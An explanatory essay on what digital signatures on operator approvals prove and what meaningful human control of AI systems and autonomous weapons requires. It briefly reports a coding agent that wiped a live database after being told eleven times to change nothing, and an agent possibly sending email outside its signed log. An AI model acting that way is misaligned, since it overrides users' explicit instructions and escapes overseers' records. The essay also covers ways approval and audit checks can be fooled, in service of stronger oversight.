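# What a valid operator signature proves and what meaningful human control requires

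## Signed approvals and the demand for human decisions

A signed approval is a digital record that a named person allowed a machine to do something. When the person presses a button or touches a security key, a computer produces a short string of characters, called a signature, that others can check later. Interest in these records has grown because software now does things that only people used to do, and because many rules, some in force and some still under negotiation, reserve certain decisions for humans. A signature is an easy way to provide evidence that someone followed such a rule. The strength of that evidence depends on what the mathematics proves about a key and what the rule requires of a person, and people often confuse the two.

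Here, "operator" means the person whose approval a system needs before it may act, such as a soldier at a weapons console or an engineer in a control room.

### Why rules ask for a person

The demand for human decisions is strongest for weapons. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without anyone approving the strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activated it may not know what it will hit, or when or where. A remotely flown drone is not necessarily autonomous, because a human may still choose the target. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, all of which require judgement about a particular place and moment. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous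 Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, lists weaker accountability for violations among the risks, along with unlawful killings and algorithmic bias.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under a 1980 treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The experts' draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), calls for people to keep "context-appropriate human judgement and control". That wording changed in 2026, and a United Nations transcript shows that the delegate of Greece preferred the earlier version but accepted "control and human judgment". The November 2026 conference ended with an agreement to work on a possible accord until 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*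 (2026). The general law of armed conflict applies to these weapons, but states have not agreed on a dedicated protocol that sets how much a human must decide.

Someone whom software turns down for a job or a benefit needs a person who can review the case and change the result. The European Union's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to record events automatically and to have oversight measures that let people monitor, intervene in and interrupt them. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, note that the fields concerned include employment, essential public services and critical infrastructure, though a system in one of those fields is not automatically high-risk. They add that the Act prescribes outcomes and does not specify how to achieve them. A firm could use signatures to help show that oversight took place,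 but the Act does not require it to.

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks by operating other software. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) lists booking a flight, approving an invoice and deploying code as typical tasks. Their mistakes can be serious. *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」 AIエージェント“6つの暴走”と、人間の承認を増やしても防げない理由*, an article in the Japanese trade outlet @IT, recounts how Jason Lemkin, founder of the software conference SaaStr, told a coding agent from the company Replit eleven times to change nothing. It wiped his live database anyway, destroying more than 1,200 records.

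One response, described in *Mandato* (2026), is to put a checkpoint between the agent and the world that sorts every action the agent attempts by a fixed procedure, without a language model. The checkpoint allows an action if a signed mandate (a standing permission that covers many later actions) permits it outright, sends it to a human if the mandate requires confirmation, and refuses everything else, including anything with an expired permission or an invalid signature. A human is supposed to decide on each action sent for confirmation.

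### Why outsiders want proof

Outsiders can't easily check compliance with a rule that a human must decide, because the decision happens in someone's head, often in a room they can't enter. The US military, for example, revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing the change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes a passage on how the speed of future war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Asked for comment, a Pentagon official said that "a human is always in the loop" for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, since the passage concerns the future and the official was talking about the present, but a rival government can't verify either.

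The doctrine also ties American choices to what adversaries do. If each side believes the other has removed its human operators, each has a reason to remove its own. Proof that people still make the decisions would weaken that reason, provided the rival had grounds to trust it. Little such evidence is available now. Anews noted that public information does not always establish how far humans were involved in individual attacks.

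Auditors in ordinary companies face a more mundane version of the problem. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and the firm Strata, in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. They qualify the figure with "if representative", a reasonable caution for an industry survey. They are concerned about actions that pass every formal check, with a valid credential from a known system, but cannot be traced to a task that any person authorised. Such an action, they argue, is more dangerous than one with no credential because it looks legitimate.

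*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, proposes a corporate form through which agents would act, with a signature on every action. According to the paper, this would create a "permanent, verifiable record of who authorized what". Whether the record would identify who authorized an action depends on how the signing tools work.

### Keys, hashes, timestamps and logs

A digital signature uses a pair of keys, two long numbers that a computer generates together. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. Only the private key can produce signatures that pass a check against the public key, and nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one.

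In practice the signer's computer signs a hash of the message, for efficiency. A hash is a short code computed from data. One common kind is always 64 characters long, however much data goes in, and changing a single comma produces a completely different code. Oregon State University's *Authenticity through Cryptographic Signing*, a chapter from a textbook by Glencora Borradaile, describes the steps. The signer's computer hashes the message, transforms the hash with the private key to produce the signature, and attaches the signature to the message. The recipient applies the signer's public key to the signature to recover the hash, then computes a fresh hash from the message. If the two match, the message is unaltered and the signature came from the matching private key. Other signature schemes use different arithmetic, but the recipient learns the same thing.

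Borradaile notes that these guarantees hold only while the signer alone controls the private key. California Secretary of State guidance for public agencies likewise requires a digital signature to be "under the sole control of the person using it". The recipient also needs the right public key. An impostor who passes off their own public key as the operator's can produce signatures that pass verification, so organisations keep a register linking each key to a person.

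The California guidance also repeats the American Bar Association's account of why people sign documents. One purpose is ceremony, since signing draws the signer's attention to the act's legal weight and helps prevent "inattention or inappropriate approval". Another is efficiency, because a signature may spare later readers from inquiring beyond the face of the document. Signing a long contract with a pen serves both purposes reasonably well. When signing takes one click, most of the ceremony disappears, but later readers may still feel excused from asking questions.

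A signature does not prove when it was made, since whoever controls the computer can set its clock to any time. To timestamp data, a trusted outside party receives its hash, adds the current time and signs both together, which shows that the data existed by then. Showing that the data did not exist earlier requires a different method. Borradaile describes how Riseup, an online service, includes a link to a news article from the day of release in its signed quarterly statements, as evidence that each statement does not date from before that day.

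Somebody could still delete or rewrite an awkward record, but a tamper-evident log makes this detectable. Each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so if anyone alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the copy in the next one, which shows where the change was made. A person who controls the whole log could hide the change by recomputing every later entry, so careful designers lodge the latest hash with an outside party from time to time. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) requires logs of AI agents' actions to have an entry for every action of the chosen kinds. No party, including whoever runs the agent, can alter or deny an entry without a checker rejecting the log and locating the change. Corrections are added at the end of the log. Under *Mandato*, somebody who approves an action after the fact adds a new signed record,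 so that history changes "by appending, never by editing".

The guarantee covers what went into the log at the time. A misleading entry stays in it, perfectly preserved.

*Agent Authenticator* (2026) combines these pieces for AI agents. A person signs the hash of a mandate that names the agent, the actions it may take, the actions that need fresh approval and an expiry date. They sign with WebAuthn, the standard behind the passkeys on phones and laptops, so nobody needs new equipment. Every later action carries two yes-or-no marks. The first means that the agent is acting within its mandate. The second means that a human approved this specific action, and when it is set, the person's own signature over a hash of the action's details must come with it. The second mark therefore strictly shows only that a person's device signed a hash.

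### Fourteen minutes in a control room

In a hypothetical case, an AI system manages a regional power grid and, on a hot day, forecasts that a transformer will overload by evening. At 13:49 it sends the control room a request to disconnect one district for six hours. The grid's rules require a human to decide, and the operator on duty can approve or refuse.

The approval goes through, the district loses power, and some weeks later an auditor opens the decision record, meaning everything the control room stored about that approval. It holds four things:

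- the hash of the request;
- a key identifier, which the register links to the operator on duty;
- the time 14:03:07, which an outside timestamping service confirmed;
- a signature on the request's hash, valid against that operator's public key.

The auditor fetches the original request, recomputes its hash and finds a match. Nobody has altered the log. The auditor now asks whether someone used the operator's key, and whether the operator decided, in the ordinary sense of reading the request, weighing it and choosing.

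Suppose the operator is careful. She reads the request when it arrives, opens the load forecast, and calls the district's hospital to ask about its generators. She checks whether a series of shorter cuts, shared between districts, would protect the transformer, finds that they wouldn't, and signs at 14:03:07.

Or suppose she clicked by reflex. The request is behind thirty others, all routine voltage adjustments shown in the same grey box with the same button. A little after two she works through the queue in under a minute, and the disconnection comes up at 14:03:07. An hour later she can't name the district. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a similar pattern among users of the company's coding agent, who approve 97% of its permission prompts, most of them probably harmless.

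Or suppose she never saw it because she had gone to take a phone call, leaving the console unlocked and her security key in its slot. A colleague notices the queue and presses approve at 14:03:07. He may have read every line, in which case a human did decide, though not the one the rules made responsible.

The auditor's record is the same in all three cases. With some signature schemes it is identical to the last bit, because the same key and hash always produce the same signature. Other schemes add a random number, but that number contains no information about who pressed the button or why. The request arrived at 13:49 each time, so even if the control room had stored the fourteen-minute gap, the auditor could not use it to tell the careful operator from the one who let the queue build up.

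On the first question, the auditor can be confident that somebody used the operator's key. The answer to the second depends on which scenario occurred, and stronger authentication would settle only part of it. A fingerprint reader on the security key would have stopped the colleague, but it would not have prevented the reflexive click, because in that case the operator herself was at the right console with sole control of her key.

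Surapani and colleagues call the two levels key-holder non-repudiation and intent non-repudiation. The first means that the holder of a private key cannot credibly deny having produced a signature, and they regard it as reliably achievable. The second would also prove that a human understood and intended the specific effect, and they call it an open problem that "cannot be solved by more cryptography". They are mainly concerned with agents that receive a broad goal and choose the specific actions themselves. The grid operator had an easier task, with one specific action in front of her, but her signature still does not prove that she understood and intended its effect.

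They propose two ways to bridge it. One is to bring a human into the loop for consequential actions. The grid's rules already do this, and the auditor's difficulty is finding out whether it worked. The other is formal proof that an action falls within the original instruction. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* develops a similar idea, in which an agent would attach a compact proof that its action satisfies stated constraints before the action could proceed. A proof that the disconnection kept the hospital supplied and the transformer within its limit would be valuable, but it would be equally valid whether the operator had spent the fourteen minutes on the phone with the hospital or had not yet opened the request.

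## What a valid signature proves

To check the signature in the grid case, the auditor's software takes the operator's public key, the stored request and the signature, and returns "valid" or "invalid". Cryptographers define exactly what "valid" rules out, which is less than many people who rely on signatures assume.

### The forgery game

A signature scheme has procedures for generating a key pair, signing messages and verifying signatures. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) approves several such schemes for federal agencies.

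Cryptographers define the security of such a scheme through a game between an attacker and a referee:

1. The referee generates a key pair and gives the attacker the public key.
2. The attacker submits any messages it likes, and the referee signs every one. The attacker may study earlier signatures before choosing the next message.
3. The attacker produces a signature on some message that the referee never signed, and wins if the signature passes verification.

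A signature scheme is "existentially unforgeable under chosen-message attack" if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible probability of forging a signature on a new message, even after seeing signatures on messages of their choice. The standard is demanding because the new message can be anything, even gibberish. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026), which describes a protocol for recording what humans delegate to AI agents, gives two assumptions under which Ed25519, a widely used scheme, meets this standard: the discrete logarithm problem on a particular curve is hard, and the hash function behaves like an ideal random one. Nobody has proved that the discrete logarithm problem is hard, but the best known attacks would take around 2<sup>128</sup> steps.

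A valid signature almost certainly means that somebody or something with access to the private key signed that message. The hash function must also make it infeasible to find two messages with the same hash, because they would share a signature.

In step 2 of the game, the referee signs every message it receives without reading it. Cryptographers designed the game this way so that a scheme stays secure even if the signer never checks what they sign. The guarantee is therefore equally strong for an operator who studies each request and for one who approves everything on the screen. A better algorithm could not distinguish the two, because the definition treats signing as a mechanical response.

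The definition also does not cover when or how often a signature is used. A saved copy of a signature stays valid, so an old approval would pass again for an identical request unless each request contains something new, such as a serial number.

*How to Count AIs*, a legal paper proposing that AI agents act through signed corporate forms, argues that observers can "verify that the action was authorized" by checking the signature. A footnote cites NIST's standard for a weaker claim, that a signature can be attributed to whoever holds the signing key. The paper's claim may work as a liability rule for damage caused by agents, since a legislature can decide that possession of the key counts as authority. But the mathematics of the signature doesn't establish what any person decided.

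### When someone used the key

A time that the operator's console writes into the signed data is only a claim. A trusted timestamp is better evidence, but Barker (2009) explains in *Recommendation for Digital Signature Timeliness* that what it proves depends on what the console sends to the timestamping service. If the console sends a hash of the request, the timestamp shows that the request existed by then, but not when anyone signed it. If it sends the signature, the timestamp shows that somebody had already signed. In the grid case, a timestamp on the signature would place the approval no later than 14:03:07.

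To prove that the approval came after a given moment, the signed data must include something that did not exist before then, as Riseup's statements do with their news links. This could be a timestamp that the console fetches just before signing, or a nonce, which is a fresh random number from whoever will check the signature. Barker describes a sequence in which the signer gets a timestamp, signs it together with the message, and then gets a second timestamp on the result. The signing must have happened between the two times, and making the requests closer together narrows the interval.

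If the grid system put a nonce in its 13:49 request, the control room would know that the signature came within the following fourteen minutes. An outside auditor would have to trust the control room about when it created the nonce, so an auditor who doesn't should ask for two outside timestamps. In April 2025 NIST (2025) proposed withdrawing Barker's guide because newer industry and international standards treat timestamping more fully, but withdrawal would not affect the guide's reasoning about intervals.

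The latest time a signature could have been made matters most when a key goes missing. If the operator reports at 15:00 that her security key was stolen, her employer revokes it, announcing that nobody should trust it from then on. The thief can still produce signatures with the clock set back to 14:00. *RFC 3161* (Adams, 2001), the internet standard for timestamping, lists checking that a signature was made before a given time as one use of a timestamp. A signature timestamped at 14:03 therefore remains valid after the theft, but one without a timestamp could be the thief's.

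### Five links from the check to the operator

NIST's overview page *Digital Signatures* lists "the claimed signatory signed the information" among the assurances a signature provides. Concluding this from the software's "valid" result requires several separate claims to be true, and concluding that the operator approved the action requires one more.

**The operator's private key made the signature.** Unforgeability supports this link, provided that the record contains a real signature. Some systems instead use a code that both sides compute from a shared secret. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for a gateway that authorises agents' actions, does this to save time and acknowledges that the gateway, which also has the secret, could have produced the code itself. The record can therefore satisfy the company that runs the gateway, but it is much weaker evidence for a judge who doesn't trust that company.

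**The key belongs to the operator on duty.** The usual evidence for this is a certificate, in which an authority ties a name to a public key and signs the pairing. Barker's *Recommendation for Obtaining Assurances for Digital Signature Applications* treats proof that the owner has the private key separately from proof of who the owner is. A registration office that checks only possession will enrol an impostor who has a key. The link between key and operator also fails when a clerk attaches a certificate to the wrong employee, or when the register still lists someone who has changed jobs.

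**Nobody else could use the key.** The EU's eIDAS regulation on electronic identification and signatures requires that the signatory of an "advanced" signature can, with a high level of confidence, keep the means of signing under their sole control. A chip that never releases the key is good evidence of this. *Agent Authenticator* grades the protection of AI agents' keys on four levels, from keys in ordinary software to hardware that also isolates the agent's code. For the human approver, it recommends passkeys tied to one device. Other passkeys synchronise through a cloud account, so someone who takes over the account may get the key.

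The paper also describes the theft of credentials stored in ordinary files. In 2025, malicious versions of Nx, a software-development tool, collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines.

Hardware doesn't stop people from sharing access. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes a case where an agent's signed log passes verification and lists three outgoing emails with attachments, but the mail gateway shows four. The agent may have sent the extra email outside its log, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The paper classes which of these happened as undecidable on that evidence, because the account is shared.

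**A deliberate act triggered the signature.** A WebAuthn device sets the user-presence flag when someone performs a gesture such as touching it, and the user-verification flag when it has also checked a PIN, fingerprint or face. The device signs both flags, so a program on the console cannot switch them on afterwards. User presence alone shows that some person was there. User verification narrows this to someone who knows the PIN or whose fingerprint or face matches the stored one, which also strengthens the case for sole control.

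A real touch can still authorise the wrong action. Malware on the console could wait until the operator touches her key to approve a voltage adjustment, then submit the disconnection instead. The flags would be correct, but she would have approved something she never chose. The reflexive click in the control-room example does satisfy this link, because the operator meant to press approve, even though she paid no attention to what she was approving.

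*Electronic Signatures* (Tullis, Constantine and Cooper, 2024), a World Bank policy note, lists recording the signer's "intent to sign" as one of the four functions of a signature. A touch is fair evidence of that intent, but intending to sign is much less than intending the consequences.

**A valid signature does not prove that the signed data describe what happened.** If the operator signs a request to cut power to one district for six hours, her signature remains valid even if the grid system leaves the district dark for nine hours, or if someone has changed the file that maps district numbers to switches. Sokolov (2026) points out in *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* that the software whose behaviour is in question usually writes the record of that behaviour. If somebody disabled a safety filter, the record would still be well formed and correctly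 signed, but it would be wrong. A later section discusses whether the screen showed the operator the same data that she signed.

Independent records help show whether an action was authorised. In the email case, *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* accepts one message as properly authorised because the logs of the agent, the authorisation server and the mail gateway agree on the recipient and the content hash, and the server recorded the user's approval. Another message was confirmed in the interface, but the server's complete log contains no permission for it. The paper finds that this message broke the rule, since a confirmation is not a grant of permission, but adds that this does not show that the user did not intend to send it. An action can also pass every check without the user having intended it.

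Each added link makes it less likely that the whole chain holds. Each row of the table below gives the probability that a link holds, given that the check passed and every link above it holds. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

| Link | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's key made the signature | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| The key belongs to the operator on duty | 0.98 | 0.979 |
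| Nobody else could use it | 0.95 | 0.930 |
| A deliberate act triggered it | 0.90 | 0.837 |
| The signed data describe what happened | 0.95 | 0.795 |

The product is about 0.84 after four links and about 0.80 after all five. None of the links concerns whether the operator understood the request, so the result would still have to be multiplied by the probability that they did.

Improving a weak link raises the four-link product far more than improving the strong one. Perfect mathematics would raise it only from 0.837 to 0.838, while raising the probability of a deliberate act from 0.90 to 0.99 would bring it to 0.92. An organisation with a sound algorithm and an unlocked console should spend its money on securing the console.

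The product is also a lower bound, because the conclusion can be true even when a link fails. Even when a colleague could have used the key, the operator was often the one who did. If that holds in four of every five such cases, the 0.95 effectively becomes 0.99, and the four-link product rises to 0.87.

The approvals an error affects depend on the link where it occurs. If a clerk enrolled the wrong person, all 500 approvals made with that key carry the wrong name, and an auditor can test them all for this error by checking the register once. Hijacked touches affect scattered approvals, and rechecking the register would not find them. Treating each signature as an independent 84% case would hide this difference.

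### Denying a signature

NIST has softened its wording on non-repudiation. An edition of its *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* replaced in 2009 described a recipient "proving" to a third party that the signatory had signed, and stated that the signatory "cannot" repudiate the signature. In the 2023 edition, the recipient uses the signature as "evidence", and the signatory "cannot easily repudiate" it. That edition also cautions that security depends on the signatory keeping the private key secret, and that following the standard doesn't make a particular product secure.

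A similar change happened to certificates. X.509, the standard certificate format, includes yes-or-no bits that indicate what a key is for. In the internet's version of the format, *RFC 5280 PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper, 2008), one of these bits is named "nonRepudiation". According to a comment in a programming library's copy of the definition on docs.rs, recent editions of X.509 have renamed the bit "contentCommitment". Red Hat's *Standard X.509 v3 Certificate Extension Reference* still includes a warning about the bit.

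The nonRepudiation bit in an X.509 certificate was renamed contentCommitment, which describes what the signer is supposed to be doing rather than how a dispute will turn out. The certificate authority sets the bit once, when it issues the certificate, so the bit describes the key's intended purpose. It can help separate a key that signs documents from one that signs random login challenges, but it doesn't show whether the holder read a particular document.

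A theorem's name can also suggest more than the theorem proves. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026), which covers human decisions about AI agents that have halted, includes a "non-repudiability" theorem. According to the theorem, if a decision about an event is signed with a key that identifies a registered person, no attacker with realistic computing power can produce a different decision about that event that verifies under the same key. The proof is that the encoding never gives two different decisions the same bytes, so changing the decision changes the bytes, and the old signature fails on them.

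That result is useful because it proves that nobody can alter the record, for example by changing "refuse" to "approve". The theorem assumes the link between the key and a registered person, and it does not rebut an operator who argues that a colleague used her key. In Surapani and colleagues' terms, it secures part of key-holder non-repudiation but adds nothing to intent non-repudiation.

### Schneier's objection and the hardware reply

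The cryptographer Bruce Schneier made the best-known case against reading a digital signature as evidence of intent in *Why Digital Signatures Are Not Signatures* (2000). He thought American states and the federal government had made a mistake in recently giving digital signatures legal force. A judge who sees a paper document with Alice's signature has reason to believe she held it, read it and agreed to it. (Schneier admits this is simplified, since a court may still need Alice's testimony or a handwriting expert.) With a digital signature, the judge doesn't know whether Alice ever saw the document.

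He argues that Alice's computer does the signing, although textbooks describe Alice herself computing a formula on the message. She takes the result on faith. A rogue program could display one message and sign another, or copy her private key and use it at any time. Checking the result afterwards on the same machine doesn't help, because the untrusted machine would also run the check. Locking the key in a secure module doesn't help either, because the module still gets its instructions from the untrusted computer. The mathematics therefore authenticates the document only as far as the signing computer.

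According to Schneier, a signature proves that the private key was in a computer when that computer calculated the signature. It is a small further step to conclude that Alice entered the key, and a much larger one to conclude that she intended to sign this document. He accepts that the gap between what the signature proves and what Alice intended may not matter for small sums or between parties with an established relationship.

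He also proposed a remedy, a small trusted computer with its own screen and keyboard on which Alice would read and sign documents. Defenders of signed approvals can fairly reply that hardware has since moved in that direction. Security keys hold the private key in a chip, and phones can serve as a separate screen. In *Agent Authenticator*, when an agent attempts a risky action, a program running separately from the agent sends a summary of the action to the approver's own device. The signature covers only that action, so nobody can reuse it for another.

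*InterSAGE* (2026), which describes a protocol for agents that work across organisations, makes a related argument about denying signed entries. Only the protected core of the system, its kernel, can use an agent's signing key, and the agent's own program has no access to it. Anyone who wants to disown a signed entry must therefore claim that somebody compromised the kernel. This is an improvement on a vague claim that the computer did it, because investigators can weigh the claim against records of how well the hardware protected the key.

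The gain depends on assumptions. *Agent Authenticator* states one of the larger ones, that no attacker has administrator or kernel privileges on a developer's machine. An attacker with those privileges might corrupt the program that writes the summary and make the phone show one action while the approver signs the hash of another. This is the attack Schneier describes with his rogue program, moved to a different machine. The design also remains largely unimplemented.

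Sokolov's experiment shows how a hardware guarantee can fail in the software that checks it. He emulated a TPM, a security chip that keeps a running hash of what a computer has loaded and signs a report of it on request. He added a hash of an agent's recorded outcome, so that changing the outcome would change the report, and sent the reports to Project Veraison, an open-source verifier. The verifier rejected a report with a swapped outcome and one with a single altered byte. It accepted an old report that he resent, because its rules for that type of chip did not compare the nonce in the report with the nonce it had just issued. After he added the comparison, the verifier rejected the replay. Because he emulated the chip in software, the test provides no evidence about how well real chips resist attack.

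Even perfect hardware would not solve the whole problem. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for identifying agents, notes that a protected processor confirms that the code running is the code that was loaded. If malicious text has hijacked the agent's reasoning, the processor will still run the agent. Likewise, if an operator approved by reflex on Schneier's hand-held computer, the record would accurately show her approval but not whether she had considered the decision.

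### Approving one action or many

Instead of signing each request, a person using many of these systems can sign a mandate that lets the machine act within it for hours or months. If every action appears under the organisation's key, an outsider cannot tell which kind of approval it had. Hardman observes in *Who Is Signing?* that a key with careful internal approvals and limits looks the same from outside as a lone script with a leaked secret. The signature might represent human intent, delegated authority, automated policy or an accident.

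*Agent Authenticator* labels each action with marks for mandate and human approval. These marks replace WebAuthn's two flags because software cannot touch a security key. An auditor can then count how many actions a person approved individually. The design also requires any mandate that one agent passes to another to be narrower than the original.

*Mandato* marks each permission in the signed mandate as automatic or needing confirmation. The mandate can also limit how the agent uses a tool and set a quota, such as a maximum total payment. When an agent passes part of its authority to another agent, a permission marked "confirm" can never become "automatic". The signed mandate thus records who decided that a class of actions could run unattended. *Mandato* notes that its constraints "bound *authority*, not *judgment*".

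Some designs are meant to carry the human's purpose along with the permission. Dalugoda's HDP token names the authorising person, states the purpose in free text, expires after 24 hours by default and collects a signed entry each time one agent hands work to another. Surapani and colleagues credit it with key-holder non-repudiation at every hand-over. In version 0.1, though, every entry is signed with the token issuer's key, so the signature alone doesn't establish which agent made the entry. Any organisation can issue tokens, and the tokens name the human in a field. An organisation's signature therefore shows that it recorded someone's approval, which is weaker evidence of approval than a signature from that person's own device. Dalugoda also concedes that malicious text could lead a legitimate agent to enter a misleading summary of its action, which the protocol alone would not detect.

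*Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) describes binding the user's exact words to the session before the agent reads any outside content, so that text it reads later cannot replace them. But if the instruction was "tidy up the customer table", preserving those words doesn't establish whether the user meant the agent to delete inactive accounts. Surapani and colleagues call this the intent gap.

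The grid company could avoid the queue of requests by having its operator sign a mandate in March. The mandate might allow the system to disconnect any district for up to six hours whenever the forecast load exceeds a transformer's limit. On a hot day in July, the system disconnects the district with the hospital. The mandate covers this action and has not expired, and her signature on it is valid. She may have thought hard about the policy in March, perhaps harder than she would have thought about one request among thirty. Her signature is evidence that she approved the policy then. If the company's rules require a person to decide on each disconnection, the mandate doesn't satisfy them, because nobody had the chance in July to ask about the hospital's generators.

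## What meaningful human control requires

To decide whether a human controlled the disconnection that the mandate allowed in July, we need to know what control requires, as well as whose key signed. The most developed accounts of control come from the debate over autonomous weapons, but their conditions apply about as well to a control room as to a missile battery.

### From a slogan to conditions

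Article 36, a small British organisation that campaigns on weapons, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. It wanted such control over individual attacks, and that year it divided the idea into information, action and accountability. People who plan or carry out an attack need to know enough about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's likely effects. A human operator has to start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and launch the attack have to answer for the result.

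A signature is good evidence that the operator took a positive action, but that action could have been a reflexive click. In a 2015 primer for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre set out three requirements for meaningful human control. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons. They must have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful. The weapon must be tested, and the operators trained, well enough for control to be effective. Horowitz and Scharre also identified a continuing disagreement over whether meaningful human control is a new duty or a principle for designing and using weapons so that soldiers can obey existing law.

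*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for delegates in Geneva by Heather Roff and Richard Moyes (2016), starts from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a human who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense. By the second premise, the operator who clears thirty requests in under a minute does not exercise control, even though she is at her own console and her signature is valid.

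Roff and Moyes admitted that the word "meaningful" mainly signals that the concept still needs a definition. They offered elements that strengthen control by degrees:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent;
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context;
- timely human action, with the possibility of timely intervention;
- accountability to a certain standard.

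They thought that where to draw the line between enough control and too little was a political choice. "Timely" intervention could mean anything from picoseconds to days, and in systems that act faster than people can, another machine could intervene.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave meaningful human control a philosophical basis in 2018 with two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. A grid system that cuts power to a hospital without generators fails this condition because it doesn't respond to its makers' moral reasons for keeping the power on. Tracing requires that, for any outcome, at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects.

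Neither tracking nor tracing requires an operator to press a button. A grid system that reliably checked for hospitals could satisfy tracking with nobody at the console, while one with an approval step that looks diligent could fail it. Tracing requires a person who understood, so a valid signature isn't enough if the signer didn't understand. The signature would still give an investigator a name, but it would be the wrong person's.

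In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz and colleagues consider AI systems in general rather than weapons. They hold that a person's oversight is effective if and only if the person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) explains causal power as the ability to influence the system in ways that matter to one's goals, and epistemic access as sufficient knowledge of the system, its state, the possible interventions and their consequences. It explains self-control as acting autonomously and keeping one's attention on the task, and fitting intentions as wanting to do the job properly.

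In practice, a person can meet some of these conditions and not others. Someone may be alert and self-controlled but have a console that doesn't work or no idea what the system is doing, or may have a good console and good information but be too tired to use them. Jobs differ in how much of each condition they need, according to Sterz and colleagues, so the same oversight can be effective in one place and inadequate in another.

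### Five conditions and what a signature adds to each

For judging a single approval, these accounts reduce to a working list:

- **Information.** The facts that bear on the decision are within the operator's reach.
- **Understanding.** The operator grasps what the action will do and why the machine proposes it.
- **Time and capacity to weigh.** The operator has long enough, and is in a fit state, to think about it.
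- **Real alternatives.** The operator can refuse or choose something else, and the system obeys.
- **Responsibility.** An identifiable person answers for the result and knows it.

The list leaves out the machine's predictability and reliability because these are properties of the machine and don't depend on any single approval. It also doesn't include appropriate intentions as a separate condition. A saboteur at the console could have the information, understanding, time and power to refuse, yet approve the disconnection because it would do harm.

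A signature helps meet the information requirement because it ties the approval to a specific request. It doesn't show whether that request contained the information that mattered. The hospital's generators might be mentioned in the signed file, on another screen, or nowhere.

It does nothing for understanding. An operator can sign a request in a language she doesn't read, and the software will return "valid".

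A signature gives limited evidence of how long the operator spent on a decision. Two outside timestamps limit how long she could have spent between them. If she approves thirty disconnection orders in a minute, she has an average of two seconds for each, too little to read them carefully. A long interval is consistent with either careful or careless reading, and no interval, long or short, shows whether she was awake.

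An approval is especially poor evidence that the operator had real alternatives, because she didn't use them. If the grid software is set to disconnect the district at 14:05 whatever she does, her signature at 14:03 looks the same as it would in a system that waits for her approval. Signed refusals that the system carried out would be far better evidence, but an organisation where everybody always approves won't have any.

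A signature is most useful for establishing responsibility. If the links between check, key and person hold, it identifies someone who can be asked to explain and who knew this when signing. Roff and Moyes wanted responsibility to extend to people who could have intervened and didn't, but those people leave no signature. Roff and Moyes also wanted liability to reach the organisations that build and run these systems. Otherwise, a company can collect signatures from people who had no time and no way to refuse, and blame them afterwards.

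### Whether control has to come last

All this assumes that the approval that matters is the one given just before the action, and several governments reject that assumption. In 2025 the chair of the Geneva expert group asked whether people can exercise judgement and control indirectly, before the system selects and engages a target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. By the final week of talks, many delegations had answered yes, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

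Israel's delegate argued that people can exercise judgement through a system's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate the system, without supervising it continuously. The British delegate warned that concentrating on one point in a weapon's life would miss much of what keeps its use lawful. Canada held that control can be direct or indirect, and can come before or during an attack.

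Singapore gave the clearest practical objection to the proposal that people should keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement throughout a system's operation. An air-defence system may have only seconds to deal with an incoming threat, which is too little time for a human to intervene meaningfully. An approval step in such a system would produce a signature for every interception but involve almost no judgement. The person who decided where and when to switch the system on would have exercised more control than the person approving each interception.

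The United States uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its defence department's directive on autonomy in weapons, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise those levels of judgment. American officials explained in a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks that "appropriate" is flexible because no single level suits every context. A commander who judges carefully which weapon to send, where and for how long could meet that standard without anyone approving each strike.

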